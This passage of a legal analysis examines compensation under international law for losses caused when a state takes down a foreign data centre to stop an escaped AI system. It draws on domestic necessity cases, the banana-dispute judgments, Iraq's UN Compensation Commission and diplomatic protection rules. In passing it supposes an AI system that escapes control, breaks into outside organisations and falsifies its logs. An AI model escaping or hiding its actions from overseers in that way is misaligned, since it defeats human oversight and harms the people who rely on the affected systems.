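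Tribunals mainly use general principles when other rules leave an issue unresolved, and Article 27(b) deliberately leaves compensation unresolved. The acting state could reply that a tribunal should not use domestic law to impose a duty that governments would not accept between themselves. The UAE Mission to the UN raised a similar concern about a different category, principles that form within the international legal system, when it told the Commission that state consent is fundamental to creating rights and obligations.

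### Domestic rules that require payment

The best-known private case is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth during a violent storm. No tug could reach it, so the crew kept it tied up and replaced each line that broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it where it damaged the dock. If the lines had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing.

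Two judges dissented, reasoning that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners accepts the risk of storm damage. An acting state could similarly argue that a hospital that rents space in a shared data centre accepts the risk of a shutdown, although a foreign takedown is harder for a hospital to predict than a storm is for a dock owner.

French courts compensate some lawful harm under the principle of equality before public burdens. If the state imposes a sacrifice for everyone's benefit, everyone should share the cost through taxes. The harm must be abnormally serious and fall on only a few people. In *Couitéas* (1923), a landowner in Tunisia, then a French protectorate, had won a judgment entitling him to remove the people living on his estate. The government refused to send troops to enforce it because it feared serious unrest. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative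 court, held that the refusal was lawful but that the landowner could claim compensation for a loss greater than one person should bear.

The same court extended the principle to legislation in *La Fleurette* (1938). A 1934 law to protect the dairy industry banned imitation cream, so a company had to stop making its product. The judges found no sign that the legislature had meant the company to bear this cost alone, and ordered the state to pay. Neither claimant had suffered physical damage to property, which makes French law a better fit for an outage than *Vincent*. However, the loss must fall on only a few people, so the more customers a takedown disconnects, the harder it may be for any one of them to show that its loss is special.

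German law has a similar claim for special sacrifice, which goes back to the Prussian legal code of 1794. The state must compensate anyone it compels to give up individual rights for the common good. In 1953 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this to a person injured by a compulsory vaccination. A related doctrine covers property, but the modern claim covers harm to life and health, so it is the closest domestic model for the patient's death. However, a takedown does not compel the patient to do anything.

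The United Kingdom briefly had a rule of this kind for war. In 1942 a British commander ordered the destruction of oil installations near Rangoon to keep them from Japanese forces, who occupied the city the next day. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the government had to pay for such destruction even though it was lawful. The judges made an exception for battle damage. Lord Reid drew on the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, who distinguished destruction that a state chooses as a precaution from damage that fighting makes inevitable. A planned takedown looks much more like a precaution than like battle damage.

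### Domestic rules that refuse it

On 24 December 1849, John Geary, San Francisco's chief magistrate, had a house and store blown up to stop a fire spreading through the city. The owners claimed $65,000, and a lower court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California overturned that award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). It reasoned that the building would have burned anyway and that anyone may remove a house that spreads a fire, because it is a nuisance. It also held that the destruction was not a taking of property for public use, for which the constitution required payment.

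The owners were still carrying out their goods when the explosion stopped them, and they recovered nothing for the goods they lost either. The court feared that waiting for owners to save their belongings would often make the demolition useless. An acting state could make the same argument about a hospital that asked for a few hours to copy its records. But the court also said the legislature could provide for compensation and hoped it would act.

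The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex, Inc.* (1952) arose from almost the same facts as the British oil case. The US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel and transport equipment the army had taken, but not for the terminals. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which requires payment for private property taken for public use, did not entitle the owners to compensation for the terminals. The vote was seven to two, according to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. Justice Douglas argued in dissent that the public should pay when the government sacrifices someone's property for the common good.

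British law soon moved to the American position. The *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. It applied to past and future acts, inside or outside the United Kingdom, and required courts to dismiss pending claims if either side asked.

Viscount Dilhorne defended the change in the debate recorded in the UK Parliament's *War Damage Bill*. He said lawyers had generally believed before the ruling that no such right existed. The government had offered £10 million in 1949 to help businesses recover in Burma, and Burmah Oil had received about £4¾ million of it. He thought it unfair for companies whose property the army had demolished to be compensated in full when owners whose property was shelled had no legal right to anything. The same problem could arise after a takedown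 if the AI system had itself caused losses. The acting state would fully compensate the hospital it disconnected, while the system's victims might receive nothing.

The Act does not cover peacetime takedowns, so it would not by itself defeat a claim over one. But the Lords' ruling concerned wartime powers and Scottish law, and decided only a preliminary point. The ruling would be a weak basis for a peacetime right to compensation, let alone one common to the world's legal systems.

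### Bystanders in the banana dispute

Lawyers for an acting state would probably rely most on a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Justice, because the claimants were bystanders in a dispute between governments. The European Community's rules on banana imports had broken World Trade Organization (WTO) law. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to suspend tariff concessions worth $191.4 million a year. The United States then put duties of 100% on a range of unrelated European goods, including batteries made by FIAMM and spectacle cases made by Giorgio Fedon & Figli. Both Italian companies sued the Community for their losses in the American market.

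The Community's founding treaty required it to compensate for damage according to principles common to its member states' laws. The judges therefore had to compare national laws, as the International Law Commission asks, but only across the member states. In 2005 the Court of First Instance, the Community's lower court, accepted that the Community could be liable for lawful conduct. A claimant had to prove that the conduct caused actual damage and that the damage was both unusual and special. FIAMM and Fedon lost because the court considered trade retaliation an ordinary risk of exporting, and therefore did not consider their damage unusual.

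The companies lost their appeal on a broader ground. The European Court of Justice held that the lower court had been wrong to affirm that any such liability for lawful conduct existed, according to its press release, *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008). The Court found that the member states' laws agreed on liability for unlawful acts, but it found no similar agreement on lawful acts, particularly legislation. Its advocate general, who advises the judges, had urged it to recognise liability for lawful conduct. Alemanno (2008), in *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*, concluded that the judgment seemed to rule out compensation for traders hit by retaliation, at least for the time being.

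The Court left the legislature free to compensate such companies. It also accepted that the Community might be liable if a measure disproportionately impaired the very substance of a property right, but it did not regard a share of a market as property. The bank could hardly use this exception to recover its lost profit, though a company whose only copy of its data was destroyed might have a better argument.

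The similarity to a takedown is greatest when the acting state pleads a countermeasure, because WTO retaliation is also a lawful response to another party's breach. Both can hurt businesses that had no part in the dispute, and the bank's lost profit is much like the Italian companies' lost sales. If the closely related legal systems of the member states shared no principle of compensation for lawful conduct, a worldwide comparison is unlikely to find a broad one.

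But FIAMM and Fedon sued the Community, whose breach had provoked the duties, rather than the United States, which had imposed them. The equivalent after a takedown would be a claim against the host state, if its own wrongful conduct had justified the countermeasure. The companies also belonged to the side that had broken the rules, so they resemble the host state's businesses more than the user state's. And the Court was worried about limiting the freedom to legislate, whereas a takedown is an operation by officials. The judgment is strong evidence against a broad principle, but it does not settle what a state owes to innocent foreigners harmed by its own operation.

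### Whether the systems share a principle

One way to reconcile the national cases is to say that people owe compensation when they harm others to save their own property, such as a ship, but not when they act as officials to save the public, such as the residents of a city.

| Case or rule | Who was meant to benefit | Was the claimant's property dangerous or likely to be lost anyway? | Right to payment |
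|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincent* | The shipowner | No | Yes |
| French public burdens | The public | No | Yes, if the harm is abnormal and special |
| German special sacrifice | The public | Usually not | Yes |
| *Burmah Oil* | The public | Yes | Yes, until Parliament removed it |
| *Surocco* | The neighbours and the city | Yes | No |
| *Caltex* | The public | Yes | No |

This distinction does not fit France or Germany, where compensation is paid because the public benefits. It is not secure in the United States either. The Supreme Court of Minnesota remarked that when public necessity requires the taking of private property, "compensation must be made", although that point did not decide the case. The San Francisco owners sued Geary personally, and a rule that protects an official from personal ruin is little guide to whether a government should pay.

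The condition of the claimant's property explains the results better. Owners usually lose if their property was itself dangerous or about to be lost, and usually win if it was safe until someone sacrificed it. The court in *Vincent* expressly distinguished cases in which the claimant's own property was the threat. Germany's Civil Code draws nearly the same line. Under section 228, a person who damages a thing to stop a danger it posed owes nothing unless he was to blame for the danger. Under section 904, the owner of a harmless thing must tolerate damage that prevents a much greater harm, but can demand compensation.

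A user state could therefore propose a narrower principle, that anyone who saves himself by deliberately sacrificing someone else's safe property must pay for it. Under this principle, the data centre would be in much the same position as the burning house, because the danger was inside it. The tax ministry would have the strongest claim, because its files were harmless. The acting state could reply that the AI system would have destroyed the files anyway, but it would need evidence. It could also say that it destroyed the files as a side effect, whereas the crew used the dock to save themselves. The hospital's claim is harder because it lost a service rather than property, and the bank's claim for lost profit is harder still.

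The narrower principle also lacks the required range of evidence. American, French, German and British law do not represent the world's legal systems, so a user state would also need to compare laws from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some of those laws might weaken its case. Geary's lawyers, for example, cited an old Spanish code, which applied in California under Mexican law and exempted a person who destroyed a building in good faith to stop a fire.

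### From taxpayers to foreign hospitals

A shared principle must also make sense between states, and the French rule is difficult to apply there. It assumes a community whose members pay taxes to the same treasury and benefit from the same public measures. When French taxpayers compensate the maker of imitation cream, they correct an inequality among themselves. A hospital abroad is outside the acting state's community, so there is no equal sharing of burdens to restore.

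The user state can reply that a taxpayer who loses a house to a firebreak at least lives in the city the firebreak saves, and can vote against the officials who ordered it. A foreign hospital may get neither the protection nor the vote, which seems to strengthen its case for compensation. This is a good argument about fairness, but it replaces the French rule with a new one, because courts that spread a loss among citizens have not thereby accepted that those citizens should pay for losses abroad.

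The principle in *Vincent* is easier to apply between states because it does not depend on taxes or citizenship. The shipowner and the dock owner were legal equals, as states are. If the acting state protected mainly itself, it is in much the same position as the shipowner. The comparison is weaker if the takedown also protected the user state, because the acting state could then object to paying alone for protection that others shared.

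Under the maritime rule of general average, if a captain throws some cargo overboard to save the ship, everyone whose property survives shares the loss in proportion to its value, and the owner of the lost cargo bears a share too. Geary's lawyers relied on this rule when they argued that the neighbours whose buildings he had saved should contribute, if anyone had to. The rule is a promising model for states because it divides the cost among those who benefited, whatever their nationality.

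If a tenth of the property the takedown protected was in the user state, that state would bear €1.2 million of the ministry's €12 million loss, and the other states that benefited would together pay the remaining €10.8 million. They would first have to agree on what the AI system would have destroyed, which is much harder to value than a ship and its cargo. General average also applies to people who have joined a common voyage, and the standard rules that shipping contracts adopt exclude losses from delay and lost markets. Even if states accepted the analogy, the ministry might recover most of the value of its files while the bank received nothing for its lost profit.

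## Claiming from the state or company behind the AI system

The claims considered so far are all against the acting state, which caused the outage but did not create the danger. A user state could instead claim from whoever created the danger. The owners in *Surocco v. Geary* sued the official who blew up their house to stop a fire, but anyone who had carelessly started that fire would have been a more natural target. By the same reasoning, the origin state and any host state that knew about the system and let it run should pay for the losses the takedown caused, as well as those the AI system caused directly.

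A claim against the origin or host state avoids the acting state's defences, since necessity excuses only the state that acted out of it. But the user state has to prove that the origin or host state breached an obligation and that this breach caused the hospital's loss, even though another government chose to shut down the data centre.

### The duty to take reasonable care

A state is not automatically responsible for what a private developer does on its territory. It does have a duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from seriously harming other states. If it takes those steps and the harm happens anyway, it has not breached that duty.

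The International Court of Justice (2025) explained the current standard in its advisory opinion on climate change. A state breaches the duty if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm. How much it must do depends on circumstances such as the likelihood and severity of the harm, the scientific information available and the state's capabilities. A country with leading AI developers would therefore probably have to do more than a small country that only hosts a data centre.

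The Court also held that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate the private company, so the claimant does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the state. This answers an objection an origin state would certainly raise, that a private company did the damage. A user state would have to prove that regulation was inadequate, but not that the government directed the developer.

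The opinion is not binding, and it concerned harm to the environment. States disagree about whether a similar duty applies to computer networks. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 sets out such a duty in Rule 6, but Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether it is binding law. Most of the manual's experts thought the duty requires a state to stop a harmful operation that is under way or about to start, not to guard against every possible one. On that view, a host state that ignores a warning breaches the duty, but an origin state might not breach it by having weak AI laws.

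### Whether states must regulate dangerous AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are obliged to regulate AI in advance if it might cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The precautionary principle began in environmental law and has spread to public health, and they regard it as a general principle of international law.

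A 2011 advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining connects precaution to due diligence. In it, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state must respond to plausible indications of a risk even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

Druzin and colleagues concede that the principle's meaning is unclear, and that on a weaker reading it permits states to regulate but does not require them to. They would like developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, but accept that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. A user state would therefore still have to prove the origin state's failure.

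The article is about extinction and does not discuss who should pay for an outage. But a user state might not need the precautionary principle, because AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations, and an origin state can hardly argue now that an escape was unforeseeable. It is harder to say what a reasonable government would have done about that risk. The claim against the origin state would be strong if its officials knew that the developer's systems had escaped before and demanded no changes, but weak if they had inspected the developer and it had hidden its test results from them.

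### A host state that knew and did nothing

A claim against a host state depends mostly on what that state knew. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the mines lay. This precedent is helpful to a user state, which has the same difficulty finding out what another government knew. Its best evidence would be a warning that the acting state sent before the takedown and the host state ignored. Without a warning, the host state may have known nothing, especially if the AI system was falsifying its logs, as in Colgan and colleagues' example.

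An acting state that defends the shutdown as a countermeasure may already have evidence that the host state acted wrongfully. The user state needs that evidence too, but the acting state may refuse to release its intelligence.

### Whether better care would have prevented the outage

Compensation requires a causal link between the breach and the damage. According to the International Court of Justice, the link must be "sufficiently direct and certain". A court cannot presume the link, even in a case as complex as climate change. But a state does not escape liability merely because the damage had other causes.

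When the breach is a failure to act, the claimant has to show that action would have prevented the harm. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). It found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because nobody had shown with sufficient certainty that Serbian action would have averted it. An origin state could similarly argue that the AI system would have escaped even from a well-regulated laboratory.

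The causal link is easier to prove against a host state that had been warned. It could have ordered the operator to isolate the right servers, and the acting state would then have had no reason to intervene. The host state's best reply is that an orderly shutdown would also have disrupted the hospital. In the worked example, the hospital lost €4 million on days one to four. If an orderly shutdown would have taken it offline for one day, the host state's failure caused €3 million of that loss.

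### How Iraq paid for the invasion of Kuwait

Even if better care would have prevented the emergency, the acting state's decision still comes between the breach and the outage. The main precedent on such decisions comes from the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In Resolution 687, the Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss to foreign governments, nationals and companies resulting from its invasion and occupation. The Council then created the UN Compensation Commission to decide the claims, and a fund to pay them out of Iraq's oil revenue.

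A Governing Council, made up of the Security Council's current members, set the rules. Nineteen panels of experts decided whether each loss was direct, whether the claimant had suffered it and how much it was worth. Governments filed almost all claims, for their nationals and companies as well as for themselves. Gaffey (2022), in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, describes six categories of claims. The last column of the table shows which categories the victims in the worked example would probably have belonged to.

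| Category | Claims | Compensation | Victim in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | Fixed at $2,500, or $5,000 for a family | None |
| B | Serious injury, or the death of a spouse, child or parent | Fixed at $2,500, up to $10,000 for a family | The patient's family |
| C | Individuals' losses up to $100,000 | Assessed | The patient's family, for further losses |
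| D | Individuals' losses above $100,000 | Assessed | The patient's family, for larger losses |
| E | Companies and public sector enterprises | Assessed | The bank, and perhaps the hospital |
| F | Governments and international organisations | Assessed | The tax ministry |

Claimants filed about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352 billion. About 1.5 million claims succeeded, and those claimants received $52.4 billion, or 15% of the sum claimed. Individuals made up 99.7% of the successful claimants, but companies, governments and other organisations received more than three quarters of the money.

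Every individual with a successful claim in categories A to C received an initial payment of up to $2,500 before any company or government received anything, and the injured and bereaved had received their full awards by the end of 1996. The largest awards took much longer to pay. Iraq at first contributed 30% of its oil export revenue, but the Security Council cut this to 25% in 2000 and 5% in 2003, and payments into the fund stopped for about three years while Iraq fought Islamic State. The fund made its last payment in January 2022, and claimants received no interest. Claimants against a user state could expect a slower process, since Iraq had accepted liability and the fund had a reliable source of income.

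### Losses caused by the response

The Governing Council decided that direct losses included those from military operations or the threat of military action "by either side". Iraq therefore had to pay for damage the coalition caused while lawfully driving it out of Kuwait. This is probably the closest precedent for making an origin state pay for a takedown.

The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1999) sets out one panel's findings on how far this liability extended. It covers 178 claims by companies, most of them for business lost outside Iraq and Kuwait. When Iraq fired missiles at Israel, the Israeli government imposed curfews, closed schools and some factories, and banned the stockpiling of certain dangerous substances. Israeli companies claimed for the business they had lost, although their own government had given some of the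 orders that stopped them working.

The panel held that a third party's act does not break the chain of causation if it is a reasonable and foreseeable consequence of the original wrong. The Israeli orders met this test because a government has a duty to protect its citizens from attack. Tourists' decisions to stay away from Israel were also foreseeable. The panel also accepted lost-profit claims from businesses with no physical damage, which would help the bank in the worked example. For instance, it awarded the Tel Aviv Hilton $753,244 of the $6.5 million the hotel claimed.

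Claimants in other countries did much worse. The panel rejected all 67 Egyptian claims, mostly from hotels and tour operators, because Iraq had made no specific threat against Egypt and most of the country was out of range of Iraqi missiles. It also rejected the claims from Cyprus, although coalition aircraft had used bases there, because a staging area is not part of the combat zone. The panel required more than a general sense of danger, and the hospital's loss is more specific than that because the takedown cut off a service it was using.

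The trade embargo that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in response to its invasion of Kuwait is the best precedent for an origin state. Many foreign companies lost business because of the embargo. In the UN Compensation Commission's *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation of Kuwait* (1993), the Governing Council refused to compensate losses that resulted only from the embargo, because their link to the invasion was not direct enough. A claimant could still recover in full if the invasion itself would have caused the same loss.

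Like the Israeli orders, a takedown is a government's attempt to protect people from an immediate danger. But it hurts people in other countries, as the embargo did, while the orders mainly hurt businesses in Israel. The user state's best answer is that the embargo's effects spread through whole markets, whereas the takedown disconnected a particular hospital on a particular day. The Governing Council didn't explain the embargo decision in enough detail to show whether this difference would have mattered. If the Security Council itself ordered the takedown, that decision would be a close precedent against the user state.

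### Extending the precedent without the Security Council

No court had to decide whether Iraq was liable, because the Security Council had settled the question under its powers to restore peace and Iraq had expressly accepted liability. A user state is unlikely to get a similar resolution, because the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, can both veto one.

The UN Compensation Commission panel's rule on intervening acts is easier to extend to other cases because it did not depend on the resolution. The panel found that the Governing Council's decisions did not cover intervening acts and that customary international law had no specific rule on them, so it relied on general principles of law, as another tribunal could. The rule that Iraq must pay for operations by either side has less authority elsewhere because a political body adopted it for one war.

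Iraq also started that war deliberately, whereas an origin state would usually have been careless. In its commentary on Article 31, the International Law Commission says that whether the state caused the harm deliberately, and whether the breached rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm, may affect how close the causal link must be. On the second factor, the user state could argue that states must control dangerous AI partly so that other states do not have to stop it by force.

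The origin state could cite a different panel decision, which is in the International Committee of the Red Cross's online casebook. That panel refused well-documented claims for injury and death because Iraq controlled neither the people who caused the harm nor the places where it happened. An origin state likewise does not control the foreign data centre or the government that disables it.

### Dividing the nine days

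If the panel's test applies to the worked example, liability probably changes on day five. Shutting down the data centre during the emergency was a reasonable and foreseeable response, so an origin state that had breached its duty would owe the €24 million lost on days one to four. Keeping the site offline after the danger had passed was not reasonable and may break the chain of causation. The user state would then have to claim for days five to nine from the acting state, which would owe up to €30 million if it had breached the user state's rights. Liability for the ministry's €12 million depends on whether destroying the files was a reasonable part of stopping the AI system.

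A claim against the origin state is therefore strongest for the days when the acting state has the best defence. The 1999 panel divided one claim in a similar way. It compensated a Jordanian bus company for contracts with Iraq that the company could not perform up to 2 March 1991, but not for later losses, which the panel attributed to the embargo.

A user state that claims against both the acting state and the origin state would have to call the takedown excessive in the first claim and reasonable in the second. The conflict is smallest if the user state objects only to the site being kept offline after the emergency ended. If it argues that the acting state should never have disabled the site, the origin state will quote that argument to show that the takedown broke the chain of causation.

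### When several states are responsible

Suppose the origin state failed to regulate the developer and the host state then ignored a warning. Under Article 47 of the ILC Articles, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can claim from any of them. It cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may seek a contribution from the others.

The two failures in this example are separate wrongful acts that led to the same damage, so Article 47 does not quite fit. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay for all the damage to the British ships, although it did not find that Albania itself had laid the mines. This suggests that the host state might owe the whole loss. But the Court recalled in its climate opinion that it may sometimes divide responsibility for an injury among those who caused it, so a user state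 would be wise to claim from both states if it can.

The ban on double recovery applies in any case. If the origin state pays €3 million of the hospital's €4 million loss for days one to four, the host state can owe at most €1 million for the same days. A voluntary payment from the acting state for that loss should also reduce the remaining claim.

### Suing the developer

The victims could also sue the company behind the AI system in a national court. The hospital and the bank would first have to overcome the reluctance of many legal systems to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal the power cut had spoiled and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal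 it could not process during the outage. The bank's lost profit is much like the profit the factory could not recover. The ministry has a better claim if the court treats its data as property.

The developer would also argue that the loss was too remote because a foreign government had deliberately caused it. A court might apply a foreseeability test like the panel's, but national laws differ.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier because it covers software, including AI, and does not require proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect. It gives rights only to individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The patient's family might have a claim under it, but the hospital, the bank and the ministry would not. The family's claim would fail if the system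 had escaped before the developer released it, because the directive exempts a company that never put the product on the market or into service. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The right defendant may also be unable to pay. The mid-sized firm that ran the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example might not survive a €66 million judgment, especially if the AI system's direct victims were also suing it. A state is a safer debtor, though it may take a long time to pay, as Iraq did.

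### Choosing between the origin state and the acting state

If the user state can prove its case, the origin state should owe more than an acting state that successfully pleads necessity. It would owe full reparation, including lost profit, so the bank could claim the €12 million in profit it lost on days one to four. The user state would also avoid suing a government that may have protected it from the same AI system. Origin states would have a financial reason to regulate developers before an escape, when prevention costs least.

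Evidence is the main obstacle. A claimant can easily show that the acting state disabled the data centre, but the origin state and the developer hold the records of what the origin state knew and required. A court may draw inferences if they refuse to produce the records, but it can't assume that an escape proves poor regulation.

A user state may be unable to identify the origin state. A company in one country might adapt a model from a second country and run it in a third, and the system might then copy itself elsewhere. If anyone can download the model, investigators may find out who trained it but not who made it dangerous. Claiming against the host state is then more practical, because the location of the data centre is known.

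The claim fails if the origin state took every reasonable precaution. In 2011 the seabed chamber advised that a state that had properly supervised a mining company would owe nothing for the company's damage, even if the company could not pay in full, and suggested a trust fund to cover the shortfall. A hospital harmed by a takedown could also be left without full compensation if the acting state had a valid defence, the origin and host states had both been careful and the developer was bankrupt. Some treaties make states or operators liable without fault for particular dangers, but none was written for an escaped AI system.

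## Deciding who may bring the claim

A claim can fail if the wrong government brings it or if it is brought too early. In the worked example, the user state can claim the hospital's and the ministry's €21 million in losses as its own. To claim for the bank's €45 million loss and the patient's death, it needs diplomatic protection, which has its own conditions.

### Losses of the state itself

A state may claim in its own name if it is injured under Article 42 of the ILC Articles. The simplest case is the breach of an obligation that the acting state owed to the user state individually, such as one in a treaty between the two. Breach of a customary duty not to interfere with another state's tax collection probably qualifies too, because each state owes that duty separately to every other state.

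If the acting state owed the obligation to a whole group of states, the user state must show that the breach specially affected it. The commentary in the United Nations collection gives the example of pollution on the high seas. The polluter breaches a duty to every party to the law of the sea convention, but only the states whose beaches or fisheries suffer are injured. By analogy, a state would qualify if the takedown closed one of its hospitals, but not if it only slowed some websites for its citizens. One takedown can injure several user states, and each can then claim for its own losses.

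The government must also make a formal claim. A protest is not enough unless it demands something specific, such as compensation.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) reserve diplomatic protection for people and bodies that are not part of the state. This usually excludes municipalities and state-controlled universities but includes private universities. By the same reasoning, the user state claims directly for a hospital that its health ministry runs, but needs diplomatic protection to claim for a private one. Some public bodies are harder to classify. A public hospital with its own legal personality and independent management, for example, could be treated as part of the state or as separate from it. Government ownership of a bank's shares does not by itself make the bank part of the state.

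### Nationality of people and companies

Diplomatic protection rests on the legal fiction that a state taking up its national's case is asserting its own right. The Permanent Court of International Justice held this in *Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* in 1924. The International Law Commission calls it an exaggeration, but it explains why the government controls the claim and why the victim's nationality matters so much.

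A person's nationality depends mainly on the law of the state that grants it, and the user state need not prove any closer link. If the hospital's patient was a foreign visitor, the visitor's home state would have to claim for the death, although the user state could still claim the hospital's €9 million. If the patient was a national of two other states, either could claim against the acting state. If one of the patient's two nationalities was that of the acting state, the other state could claim only if its nationality was predominant.

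The Commission also proposed that a state may protect refugees and stateless people who live there lawfully and habitually. An English court held in 2006 that this proposal was not yet law.

A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The Commission makes an exception if foreigners control the company, it does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and both its management and its financial control are in another state. That other state then counts as the home state. If management and financial control are in different states, the state of incorporation can still bring the claim.

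The victim must also keep the same nationality from the date of the injury until the government officially presents the claim. This rule prevents victims from changing nationality to gain a more powerful protector. People who change nationality for unrelated reasons, such as marriage, may be exempt, but companies have less leeway. In the *Orinoco Steamship Company* case, a British company had transferred its claim against Venezuela to an American successor. The umpire allowed the claim only because a special treaty permitted it.

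The bank should therefore be careful about a merger, which could leave no state able to bring its claim. If the bank reincorporates abroad before the user state presents the claim, it is no longer that state's national, and it was not yet a national of its new home state at the time of the takedown. If the outage itself destroys the bank, however, the user state can still claim.

### Whether a cloud customer must first sue abroad

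Before a government takes up a private claim, the victim must normally exhaust local remedies, meaning those in the state accused of the wrong. This gives that state a chance to correct the wrong itself. The bank would have to sue in the acting state and appeal as far as possible, even to a court that chooses which appeals it hears. It would also have to raise the essence of the argument that its government will later make.

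The ministry need not exhaust local remedies, because that rule does not apply to a state's direct injuries. But the user state may lose this exemption if it combines its own losses with those of its nationals in one claim. Under the International Law Commission's test, a tribunal asks whether the claim is preponderantly about injury to the state or to its nationals. In *Elettronica Sicula* (1989), the United States argued that Italy had injured it directly by breaking a treaty, but the International Court of Justice found that the alleged damage to two American companies pervaded the whole claim.

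The acting state could point out that €45 million of the €66 million is the bank's, but a tribunal considers the subject of the dispute and the remedy as well as the sums. Still, the user state would be wise to present the bank's claim separately, so that the ministry does not have to wait for the bank's appeals.

The bank can skip the acting state's courts if they offer no reasonable possibility of effective redress. A high cost or a poor chance of winning is not enough. But the exception would apply if those courts had no jurisdiction over military operations abroad, or if a statute like the War Damage Act 1965 required them to dismiss the case.

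A more promising exception covers victims who had no relevant connection with the responsible state at the date of injury. The Commission had in mind people harmed by pollution or radioactive fallout from another country, or by the shooting down of their aircraft. A farmer under a radioactive cloud from the Chernobyl nuclear plant had not accepted the risk of having to use the responsible state's courts, as someone does by moving to a country or doing business there.

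A remote cloud customer seems to fit this exception well, at least for claims against the acting state. The bank rented computing in the host state and had no reason to expect that a third government would switch it off. Owning a branch in the acting state should not change this, because only a connection related to the injury counts.

The answer is less clear if the cloud provider is a company from the acting state. The bank's contract might even send disputes to that state's courts, but the bank accepted those courts for disputes with a supplier, not for a claim against the government. A claim against the host state for ignoring a warning is harder to fit into the exception. If the bank deliberately chose to keep its data in the host state, its connection to that state relates closely to the outage. If the provider moved the data there without asking, the bank could deny that it had accepted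 any risk.

The exception is uncertain because the Commission found no clear guidance on it in court decisions or state practice. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, Canada did not insist on local remedies, possibly because the injury was to the United States directly or because the arbitration agreement did not require them. Other tribunals have applied the local remedies rule to victims with no voluntary link to the state. A cautious bank would therefore sue in the acting state before the deadline, while its government argues that the bank did not have to.

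### Companies, shareholders and subsidiaries

*Barcelona Traction* shows how strictly the law separates a company from its owners. The company was incorporated in Canada and had kept its registered office there for over 50 years, so Canada, not Belgium, was entitled to claim against Spain. The International Court of Justice feared that letting every shareholder's government claim would create "confusion and insecurity in international economic relations".

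The Court recognised that a shareholder's state can claim for the shareholder's own rights, such as the right to vote or to receive a declared dividend. That state can also claim if the company has legally ceased to exist, but not if it is only financially paralysed. The International Law Commission adds that the company must have ceased to exist for a reason unrelated to the injury. If the injury caused the company to cease to exist, the company's home state keeps the claim.

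Suppose €15 million of the bank's €45 million loss fell on a subsidiary incorporated in a neighbouring country. The user state could claim only the other €30 million, even if the bank owned every share in the subsidiary. The neighbouring country would have to claim the €15 million, and it might not bother if the subsidiary's profits normally went abroad. If the neighbouring office was only a branch, with no legal personality of its own, its loss would be the bank's and the user state could claim the full €45 million. Under the same rule, the user state can claim for a bank incorporated there even if foreigners own all of it.

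A subsidiary in the acting state is in a worse position because its home state harmed it. The Commission lets the shareholders' state bring a claim if the acting state required local incorporation as a condition of doing business. This exception may help banks, since some regulators require foreign banks to set up a local company.

For a cloud provider, which state can claim depends on which company in the group owns the servers. If a foreign company owns them directly, the state where it is incorporated can claim for the damaged equipment, and the host state can claim for the violation of its territory. If a local subsidiary owns them, the host state can make both claims and the parent company's state usually can make neither. A provider from the acting state cannot obtain diplomatic protection against its own government and would have to rely on domestic law.

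None of this lets the provider's home state claim for the customers. Under the law of the sea, by contrast, a ship's flag state can seek redress for the whole crew, whatever their nationality. In the *Saiga* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea allowed Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to claim for a mostly Ukrainian crew. The tribunal thought that requiring each person to seek protection from their own government would cause undue hardship.

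When a data centre has customers from 40 countries, states could sensibly let one government claim for all the customers, though they have no such rule at present. The host state would be an awkward choice to bring the claim if it had ignored warnings about the AI system.

### States that were not injured

Article 48 of the ILC Articles allows some states to bring a claim even though the takedown did not injure them. The breached obligation must either protect a collective interest of a group to which the claiming state belongs or be owed to the international community as a whole, as the prohibition of aggression is. A breach of one user state's sovereignty would not be enough, because the state that carried out the takedown owed the duty to respect that sovereignty to the user state alone.

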